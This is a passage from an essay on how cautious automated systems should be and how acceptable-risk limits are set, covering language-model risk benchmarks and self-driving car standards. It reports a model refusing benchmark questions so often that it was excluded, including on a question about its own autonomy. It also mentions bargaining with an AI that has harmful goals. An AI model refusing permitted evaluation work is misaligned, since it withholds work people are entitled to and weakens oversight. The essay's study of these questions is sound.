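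Thoma's argument poses a problem for dividing responsibility between users and designers, as many writers would. If the car follows the cautious rule, its designers can object to being held responsible for the extra deaths, and if it follows the risk-neutral rule, its users can object to being held responsible for a gamble they would have refused.

A reader's comment on Thoma's shorter article for the London School of Economics points out another difficulty. If a reasonable person could choose either accident, then studying what reasonable people do won't tell a designer which one to program. Users could each choose their own setting, which works well enough when they are risking their own money or time. It works badly for the lane change, because the owner of a car has no better claim to decide how much danger is acceptable than the person at the roadside has. Decisions that endanger strangers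 need somebody who can represent everyone affected, and that favours the regulator's point of view. (Even a regulator who minimises total deaths may be treating people unfairly if the same ones bear the risk every time.)

### When machines fail together

Thoma's calculations assume that the rescues are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others. If they are correlated, the standard deviation of the number of successes is

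√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

where n is the number of rescues, p the chance that each succeeds, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. With 100 rescues and no correlation, the standard deviation is 5. With a correlation of 0.1, it is √(25 × 10.9), or about 16.5. The risky rule saves fewer people than the safe one if 33 or fewer rescues succeed. That is more than three standard deviations below the average of 50 in the first case but only about one in the second, so the chance of it rises from under 0.5% to roughly 16%.

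The approximate chances that the risky rule saves fewer people are as follows:

| Correlation | 100 rescues | A very large number of rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | almost zero |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Thoma says that the risky rule becomes more attractive as the number of independent cases grows. If the cases have a correlation of 0.1, adding more of them hardly helps. Even a million rescues would leave about a 15% chance of a worse total, because a shared factor affects all of them. The risky rule still saves an average of 1.5 lives per rescue, so a designer who already accepts risk neutrality has no reason to change their mind. But Thoma's case for risk neutrality depends on a better total being nearly certain, and with this correlation it isn't.

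Machines that share software are likely to make correlated errors. A hundred copies of one program, trained on the same data, will tend to make the same error about the same kind of accident, whereas a hundred human coordinators will make different errors, many of which will cancel out. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated with one another, as well as fast and numerous, and give the example of sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

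In the lane case, suppose there is a 1% chance that the software contains a fault that makes it misjudge the speed of approaching cars, and that this would raise the chance of a crash from 0.1% to 1%. The expected number of deaths over 100,000 lane changes is then

0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 218

which is still well below the 300 expected from staying. But there is now a 1% chance of about 2,000 deaths. A regulator could reasonably refuse that gamble, though refusing it would probably cost about 100 lives.

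The regulator may not have to refuse, because a shared fault is also easier to find and fix than a hundred separate human failings. At a crash rate of 1%, the fault would probably show up within a few hundred lane changes, and the developer could withdraw the software long before the 100,000th. Withdrawing the software works if the lane changes are spread over months, but it would not help much with a fault in stormwater controllers that first appears when one storm hits thirty towns on the same night.

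Caution therefore makes more sense when regulators apply it to the total harm from a fleet than when engineers build it into every decision. A regulator worried about a disaster that kills 2,000 people could require developers to release updates to a few cars first, or prevent every car on the road from running the same software. Both measures make such a disaster less likely without making each car choose the option that kills more people on average.

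### Letting users set the level of risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set the attitude to risk of software agents that book travel, invest money or send messages for somebody. On the proxy model, the agent represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. On the off-the-shelf-tool model, the agent is a product for getting good results, and its developers set its attitude to risk or offer a few versions, much as pension providers offer conservative, moderate and aggressive funds.

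Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client discovers that their financial adviser secretly made a wild bet with their savings, and that it paid off. If the client values caution only as a means of getting money, they have lost nothing. But if they also value not having such risks taken with their savings, they have lost something despite being richer, and the proxy model suits them.

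Developers can choose a middle course between deferring completely to the user's attitude to risk and using a single fixed attitude. They can copy the user's attitude but refuse extreme ones, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or use different attitudes for different tasks. Some limits are clearly necessary, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

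The proxy model also needs accurate information about users' attitudes to risk, which is hard to get. Researchers usually ask people to choose between hypothetical bets, but the answers vary with the method and often fail to predict what the same people do with real money. Someone who is cautious about investments may also be reckless about their health. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest a cruder approach, in which users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and receive a matching agent. For example, a travel agent would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent could then adjust to the user's behavior, but only for travel.

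Overall they favour the off-the-shelf model, which seems right for most purposes. A developer can test three versions of a travel agent and publish how often each one misses a flight, but can't do this for a million individually tuned agents. Copying users' caution can also work against what they want. Someone who makes the safe choice for every investment will almost certainly retire with less money than someone with a mixed portfolio, so an agent that copies a user's caution about each investment may undermine their wish to be safe in retirement.

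### The case for the most cautious default

Sometimes a designer doesn't know what the affected people want, or knows that they want different things. Buchak argues that in such cases one should choose as the most risk-avoidant reasonable person would. If you drive a carpool and find that the back seatbelts are broken, you need everyone's permission to drive without fixing them, but you don't need permission to fix them and arrive late, even if everyone would rather have taken the risk. Buchak takes this asymmetry to be part of ordinary morality and doesn't derive it from anything deeper.

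Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of a loss but not of a missed gain. A financial planner who is more cautious than a client makes losses less likely but takes away a chance of higher returns, and the client can fairly complain about that. Treating a loss as worse than an equal missed gain is already risk-averse, so the principle partly assumes what it is supposed to justify.

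This objection is strong for investments but weaker for the person at the roadside, who gains nothing when a car passes faster. A bigger problem on the road is that the most cautious choice often differs between people. When a car might have to brake hard, the most cautious pedestrian wants it to brake at the first sign of movement, while the most cautious passenger worries about whiplash and the lorry behind. Buchak's principle doesn't determine whose caution should take priority. Applying it to one decision at a time can also lead to many more deaths overall. In Thoma's 100 rescues, a centre that always made the most cautious choice would save 50 fewer people on average.

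The principle works best as a temporary default when a risk falls on one person whose wishes are unknown, such as a new user of an investment agent. The developer can ask that user what they want and change the setting.

### Measuring risk attitudes in language models

In a conventional car or valve controller, engineers set the attitude to risk with a number, such as the size of the tail in CVaR. Agents built on language models have no such number, so researchers have to infer the agents' attitudes to risk from their choices.

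In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing, worth 10 on average. They varied the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. Because the offers were whole numbers, a model that accepted 10 but refused 9 had an estimated switching point of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. A lower switching point means more caution.

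OpenAI's full-sized models moved from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly neutral. When the researchers told nine models from several developers who would receive the tokens, five of them changed their choices depending on the recipient. All five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. These are the results for four of the nine:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
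|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The models were also more risk-averse when the stakes were higher. For gambles worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average value in exchange for certainty. For gambles worth $10 million, they gave up about 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. Testing an agent with small sums would therefore understate how cautious it would be with a pension fund.

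Most of the models also stayed close to risk-neutral in realistic stories. Judging by their explanations, older models could usually calculate the average correctly but more often let details of the story override it, while newer ones tended to calculate it and act on it. Claude Opus 5, however, made strongly cautious choices in six of thirteen stories. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a certain return and a 50-50 chance of a higher or lower one. In a sample answer, Opus 5 chose the certain return because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them.

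That argument rests on diminishing marginal value rather than pure risk aversion, and even a risk-neutral pension manager should take it seriously. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the study's method can't separate the two. A model that averages the percentages may look like a good risk-neutral decision-maker when its calculation leaves out what the money is for.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. It refused one question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. Such a large effect from the order of the options is hard to interpret as an attitude to risk. The main tests also used only 50-50 gambles and hypothetical choices, so they provide little evidence of how the models would handle the risks that matter most in driving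 and flood control, which have very small probabilities.

A risky choice can also come from underestimating the danger. An agent might recommend driving close to a pedestrian because it rates a collision as nearly impossible, or because it recognises the danger and accepts it. Better predictions would correct the first error, but not the second, which comes from the agent's attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the two by measuring how a model's decisions change with the level of risk it perceives. Most models in that study kept their relative position, from cautious to bold, across very different tasks. This is compatible with Mikaelson and colleagues' findings, since a model can remain bolder than the others while all of them become more cautious as the stakes rise.

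### Changing risk attitudes by instruction and training

The simplest way to change a language model's attitude to risk is to tell it how cautious to be. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), researchers gave agents descriptions of risk-seeking, neutral or risk-averse characters. The agents then did a task that 764 people had completed, searching for food in nine places where better rewards came with a higher chance of attack by a predator. They had to learn the danger from experience. Across eight versions of the descriptions, the agents' choices grew bolder from risk-averse to neutral to risk-seeking, as intended.

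But an instruction can also make an agent cautious where caution has no use. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. Without special instructions, the models bid 2.67 units too low on average. When told to be risk-averse, they bid 4.71 units too low, and when told to seek risk, Claude bid 8.40 units too high.

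Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution more permanent. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always part of their instructions. Each model wrote answers to everyday decision problems, and a copy of the same model that could see the description scored them. The target was a formula under which extra money quickly loses value:

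u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. An agent following it would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. It would also turn down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600, so the aim was moderate caution, not a refusal to gamble.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have argued that an AI with harmful goals would be easier to bargain with if it were risk-averse about its own resources, because it might then accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing much more. The purpose is to protect people from the AI, but this requires the AI to be cautious about what it gets for itself, not about what happens to people.

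The training worked, though unevenly. In tests that changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on worked examples or pairs of preferred answers. On the two Gemma models, those simpler methods did as well or better. Character training on Gemma carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, but only weakly to decisions about lives saved or a user's money.

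The weak effect on lives may be an advantage. If an agent applied the same formula to lives instead of dollars, it would value the thousandth life saved at about 1/22,000 of the first. A rescue centre that worked this way would have almost no reason to keep a large disaster from growing. Designers who want an agent to be cautious about its own resources should therefore check that this caution does not affect its decisions about people.

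They should also check for other changes. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question where the target agent would be nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which would be a serious flaw in a system that has to leave room in a basin for tomorrow's storm.

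## How a number for acceptable risk is derived

After deciding how cautious a system should be, engineers and regulators still need a number for how much danger it may impose, such as one death per ten million hours of driving. They have several ways to derive one, and most start from a risk that people already live with. How much weight the number deserves depends on why people tolerate that risk.

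### Starr's inference from past behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked "How safe is safe enough?" and looked for the answer in accident statistics. He reasoned that a society that has used a technology for decades has had time to weigh the deaths against the benefits, so the present balance reveals what people will accept. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions behind this: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict future ones.

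Starr estimated the risk of death from several activities, plotted it against their benefit in dollars per person, and drew three conclusions. The public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. People seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit. Starr used similar reasoning to assess nuclear power, estimating that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station and using that rate as the criterion for nuclear stations.

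Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary fit had only three points (cars, airliners and electric power) after they dropped natural hazards, which have no benefit and which Starr had placed on the graph arbitrarily. The two fitted lines cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk can't be a constant 1,000. Starr had also relied on miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as payment for the work itself, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger.

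The estimates of benefit were as uncertain as the powers. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person. Under Starr's cubic rule, that tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

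Starr had observed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, until the risk of driving levelled off near that of disease. But Americans' disposable income roughly quadrupled while car use rose sevenfold, so they may have driven more because they could afford more cars. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, but complained that other people were quoting them as though they were laws of behaviour.

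### From "people tolerate it" to "it is acceptable"

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They saw little relationship between the risks and the benefits, and they thought most of the current risks were too high. When they adjusted each risk to a level they would accept, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit. Their answers also depended on features of the hazard other than the number of deaths, such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether the danger was new.

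So Starr was right that people will trade risk for benefit, at least in this small and unrepresentative group, but the present level of risk didn't show where they would make the trade. That is a problem for the inference as a whole, which runs like this:

1. People have lived with a certain risk for a long time.
2. If they had found it unacceptable, they would have reduced it or given up the activity.
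3. They therefore accept it.
4. A new technology with similar benefits and the same risk is therefore acceptable too.

The second premise is that people knew the risk and could do something about it. Otway and Cohen noted that accident records reflect actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. Smokers in 1940 had not meaningfully accepted the risk of lung cancer, because few of them knew about it. A pedestrian who lives beside a main road may know the danger but have no way to slow the traffic.

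A defender of Starr can reply that people give up nothing when they answer a survey. People who tell a researcher that cars are too dangerous may still refuse to pay for a safer one or vote for a lower speed limit, and their behaviour reflects these trade-offs. This is a good reason not to turn survey answers directly into a safety target, but it doesn't answer the objection to the second premise, because a pedestrian can't buy better brakes for somebody else's car.

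Even if people do accept the old risk, the last step doesn't follow, because accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting another of the same size on top of it. A hundred new technologies could each pass the test and together make life much more dangerous. The inference is stronger when the new technology replaces the old one. A self-driving car usually replaces a car with a human driver, but a delivery drone flying over somebody's garden adds a new danger.

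A risk that people have long tolerated is better evidence for an upper limit than for a target. If people have reluctantly put up with a danger for decades, a new system should not exceed it, but their tolerance doesn't show whether designers must reduce the risk further.

### British limits and the cost test

British regulators use tolerated risks as ceilings of this kind. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a report by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions with an upper and a lower limit. For workers, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. For members of the public, who may be exposed to a danger for the benefit of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and the regulator usually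 requires further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable.

Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major chemical accidents could happen, traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

The lower boundary comes from a comparison with the risks of everyday life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra risk of 1 in a million increases it by one part in 10,000. HSE also notes that people accept risks of about this size or greater when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. The upper limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and they reflect international agreements. They rarely constrain industries in practice, because most do far better.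 In 1999/2000, the risk of death was 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related industries, 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in services.

Most of the practical work is done by the cost test for ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine, and it requires an organisation to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose 100,000 self-driving cars will drive 300 million hours over their lifetimes and kill 30 people. An extra sensor would prevent 10 of those deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is

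10 × £2 million ÷ 100,000 = £200 per car

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £200 on the sensor. Under ALARP the developer has to spend more than that, but the law doesn't set a figure for how much more. In the 1980s, one regulator suggested to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk. With a factor of three, the developer should fit the sensor if it costs less than about £600.

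ALARP therefore doesn't give a number in advance. The acceptable level is the risk that remains when the next precaution would be too expensive, and it falls as sensors get cheaper. This doesn't help a developer who wants a target today, but it closes the gap in Starr's inference, because developers still have a duty to improve after they reach the tolerated level.

HSE defends combining these principles by describing the problems with relying on any one alone. Fixed limits on individual risk can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

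The average risk can also be low while some people face a risk they have good reason to object to. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. The regulator still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than average.

### Limits for large accidents

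A limit on individual risk treats one accident that kills 50 people much like 50 accidents that kill one person each. To set stricter limits for disasters, regulators use FN-curves, which plot how often accidents kill N or more people against N. A typical limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, C sets the overall level and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls. Each point on the line works like a chance constraint.

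HSE proposes one point. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The exponent determines what this implies for other accidents:

| Deaths | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 50 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |

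When the exponent a is 1, each tenfold range of accident sizes can contribute about the same average number of deaths, so the limit is close to risk-neutral. When a is 2, as the Netherlands has used for hazardous sites, the permitted contribution falls as accidents get larger. An engineer can't determine the right exponent from accident data, because the choice depends on whether 500 deaths at once are worse than 500 deaths one at a time.

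The British point comes from a single political decision. Researchers estimated the danger to people living around the oil, gas and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed their reports, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. This is the same inference Starr made, but from one case, and here the ministers knew the estimated risk and could have refused it.

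HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as flooding from a burst dam. The operator of a stormwater basin above a housing estate therefore can't adopt it without checking that it fits. An FN-curve would also fail to show the combined harm from a software fault shared by a whole fleet of cars. If the fault killed 50 people in 50 separate crashes, they would appear on the curve as 50 accidents with one death each.

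### Natural mortality and existing systems

Carmakers can choose among several methods. ISO 21448 is a standard for vehicles whose sensors or software may misjudge a situation even though nothing has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the rationales the standard suggests: as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), minimum endogenous mortality, "at least as good as" existing systems, and positive risk balance.

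Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts with the age group that has the lowest death rate, children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology should not raise it noticeably. The standard assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and gives each system an equal share:

0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year

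Turning this into an hourly limit requires an assumption about how many hours a year a person is exposed. For someone exposed every hour of the year, the limit is about one death per 900 million hours, which is close to the familiar figure of one in a billion. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, it is one death per 30 million hours. The same principle therefore gives hourly limits that differ by a factor of about 29.

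MEM works even for a technology with no predecessor, but its weakness is that it ties the risk a machine may pose to children's death rates. In Britain the death rate at these ages is now nearer 1 in 10,000, so an updated calculation would halve the limit. It is hard to see why medical progress, such as better treatment for childhood leukaemia, should require manufacturers to build safer cars. Accounts of the method also differ about which causes of death to include. The figure of 20 systems is a round guess, and a robot vacuum cleaner, a doorbell camera and two electric scooters in one household may already account for several of the 20.

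The French principle known as GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A driverless metro could therefore have more injuries at its doors if a large enough drop in collisions made up for them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the principle as requiring the new system to be better than the old one, but the French phrase means only "at least as good". GAMAB assumes that the old system was acceptable and that the two are comparable. Betschinske and colleagues suggest deriving the limit from the acceptance criteria of established systems, which would pass any overly lax criterion on to the next generation.

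A positive risk balance requires the new system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. Op den Camp and de Gelder apply it to cars by requiring fewer injuries and deaths than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. Which human to compare with is a separate choice. If self-driving cars prevented 100 deaths from drunk driving and caused 40 through new kinds of mistake, they would pass. This method handles the objection that risks accumulate better than other comparisons with existing risks do, because it subtracts the old risk before adding the new one. But the 40 people killed may not have been at risk before, and the lower total offers little to their families.

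### Where one in a billion hours comes from

Aviation has the best-known number in safety engineering. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that any failure condition with catastrophic effects on an aircraft must occur less than once per billion hours. The reasoning behind the number, in regulators' guidance for large aircraft, has three steps:

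- Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
- About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours, and new designs should do no worse.
- A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, so each may occur at most once per billion hours.

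The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The rest of the derivation is a version of GAMAB, since it uses the past accident rate as the standard for new aircraft. One in a billion is the limit for a single kind of failure, so applying it to a whole car is 100 times stricter, at least per hour, than aviation's target for all of an aircraft's systems together.

A limit of one failure per billion flight hours works in aviation partly because aircraft fleets are small. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure at that rate then has about a 9% chance of ever happening to that type. Ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would reach the same total in 11 days.

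### The arithmetic of a large fleet

Under the EU's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (2022/1426), "the manufacturer shall define the acceptance criteria" for evaluating the remaining risk (quoted in Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, *Risk Management Core*, 2024). As adopted in 2022, the regulation also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

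This table shows how many deaths a year each criterion would allow in a fleet of ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, or 3 billion hours in total. For the limits on yearly individual risk, the figures are based on the assumption that each car endangers one person, who is in it for all 300 hours.

| Criterion | Hours per death | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | 3 million | 1,000 |
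| EU indicative figure | 10 million | 300 |
| MEM | 30 million | 100 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 300 million | 10 |
| One per billion hours | 1 billion | 3 |

All five numbers have a respectable derivation, but the largest allows more than 300 times as many deaths as the smallest. The British rate is 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about one death per 8.5 million hours, or roughly 350 a year for a fleet of this size. Meeting the EU figure would therefore require only a modest improvement on present British traffic, which is among the safest in the world.

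Even the strictest number in the table can look bad to a manufacturer. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German applied research organisation, considers a driver-assistance system installed in 100,000 cars and used for 1,000 hours in each. At one death per billion hours, the expected number of deaths is

100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.1

which means about a 10% chance of at least one. With ten million cars used for 3,000 hours each, the expected number is 30. Fraunhofer argues that the established methods are out of line with the field record of mature safety-critical systems in cars, and proposes a stricter reference called "effectively no fleet incidents", or ENFLI. Under ENFLI, a critical event should be so improbable that nobody expects one in the whole fleet during the product's lifetime. If that meant a 1% chance, the smaller fleet would need a rate of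 one per 10 billion hours and the larger one a rate of one per 3 trillion.

ENFLI preferably counts violations of safety goals rather than deaths. Safety goals are top-level requirements under ISO 26262, such as that a car must not brake hard without a reason. Engineers weight each violation by how dangerous it is. In the simplest version, violating a goal in the most critical class counts as one, and each step down in class divides the weight by ten. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 doesn't state the acceptance criteria behind these classes, so the weights depend on an unwritten judgement about risk.

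The proposal makes sense for a fault such as unprovoked braking, where the manufacturer controls the cause and one incident can lead to a recall. It works less well as a standard for a whole self-driving car. A fleet that killed 30 people and saved 300 would fail, because ENFLI counts the harm the system causes but not the harm it prevents. The hourly limit is also looser for smaller fleets, so pedestrians would get less protection from a small manufacturer's car than from a best-selling one.

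### From a criterion to a test requirement

Test engineers can't directly check whether a system meets a limit on deaths. ISO 21448 therefore separates the acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, from the validation target, a value that engineers use to argue that the system meets the criterion. Putze and colleagues report that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

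Betschinske and colleagues follow the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which may brake for an obstacle that isn't there and cause the car behind to crash into it. The steps, with invented figures, are as follows:

1. Engineers identify the hazardous behaviour, which here is braking without a reason.
2. They choose a benchmark. In the example, the system must not brake for no reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.
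3. They derive the acceptance criterion from traffic statistics. If a country's vehicles travel 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 such collisions, there is one every 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 tightens the criterion to one every 4 million.
4. They convert the criterion into a validation target. If false braking events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a distance d is e^(−d / 4 million km). This falls to 5% when d is about 12 million kilometres.
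5. They drive the 12 million kilometres. If the system never brakes without a reason, they can be 95% confident that it meets the criterion. If it does so once, they need about 19 million kilometres.

The standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions in this calculation, which makes the criterion stricter. The benchmark is also strict because it counts every false braking event as a collision, though most would harm nobody. But it is too generous in assuming that the system could prevent every rear-end collision caused by a human. Engineers can correct for each of these with a further factor if they can find evidence for its size.

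Putze and colleagues found that the standard defines "acceptance criterion" in terms of risk, and so of harm to people, but also applies the term to hazards and to hazardous behaviour, which it never defines. A developer could therefore meet a target for false braking without showing how many injuries that braking causes.

For a fully self-driving car, the same method requires an impractical amount of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets the EU's indicative figure, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred test cars driving 10 hours a day would take 82 years to cover that, or 8,200 years if the target were one death per billion hours.

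Developers can instead estimate risk from individual scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to multiply the frequency of each scenario by the chance of a crash and by its consequences, and then add up the results. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car once per 1,000 hours, the car hits the cyclist in 1 of 100,000 such cases, and 1 in 20 of those collisions is fatal. This scenario adds one death per 2 billion hours to the total. Simulation can estimate the chance of a crash much faster than road tests can, but the total omits any scenario missing from the scenario database.

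Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed methods for reducing test driving. All had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace tests on real roads. A draft ISO document suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for current systems that a driver has to supervise. That amount is feasible, but it isn't derived from any acceptance criterion for deaths, so a manufacturer that does only that much needs other evidence that the car is safe enough.

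## The human driver as the standard for self-driving cars

A regulator who requires a self-driving car to match a human driver doesn't have to defend a figure such as one death per 10 million hours, but does have to choose the human. In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, compared three standards. A self-driving car could have to be

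- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning a crash for which that driver is to blame; or
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Suppose a self-driving car enters a junction on a green light while a van approaches from the left, clearly too fast to stop for its red light. The car has two seconds to brake but carries on, and the van hits it. A competent and careful driver would have noticed the van and braked, so the car falls short of the careful-driver standard. It meets the no-fault standard because the van driver was to blame. The better-than-average standard applies to the whole fleet rather than to a single crash, and the fleet passes if its crash rate, including this crash, stays below that of human drivers.

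The better-than-average standard is also the only one of the three under which a car could mount the pavement on a clear day and still count as safe enough, as long as such crashes were rare. This troubled the Law Commissions. Courts treat a death caused by a drunk driver as a crime, but under this standard a regulator would have to accept equally bad driving by an automated system.

Of 89 responses to the commissions' question, 24 favoured the better-than-average standard, 22 the careful driver and five the no-fault driver. The other 38 proposed variations or something else. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre. Cycling UK said cars should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Thatcham Research proposed a comparison with a competent driver whose car has the most advanced driver assistance available.

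Supporters of using the average human driver as the standard argued that a stricter one would keep useful self-driving cars off the road while people went on dying in ordinary cars. But the average is not a very high standard. Koopman (2023) pointed out in testimony to the US Congress that the American death rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, old vehicles and badly designed roads. A new car with good airbags could therefore have a lower death rate than average without driving any better than the people around it.

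### The UN standard and the British principles

The UN's June 2026 rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the text quoted in the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm Shoosmiths lists this requirement alongside the rule against unreasonable risk. Regulation No. 185, the version still open to objections, will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries involved object, according to the United Nations notice.

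The rules don't express the careful-driver standard as a crash rate. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers base the comparison with a careful driver on a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both.

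With a reference driver, engineers model what a careful human could have done. Suppose the car in the junction crash was travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and the modelled driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

13.4 × 0.75 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

At a constant speed, the car would cover 27 metres in two seconds, so the modelled driver would have stopped about 4 metres short of the van, and the car should have done so too. With a behaviour-based approach, an assessor would instead check whether the car slows down for vehicles that look unlikely to stop.

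Britain proposed wording for the UN guidance that allows both approaches, and chose behaviours for its own rules. The Automated Vehicles Act calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the government's draft principles adopt the lower of these as the minimum. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that departing from the UN's would delay deployment. According to the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should

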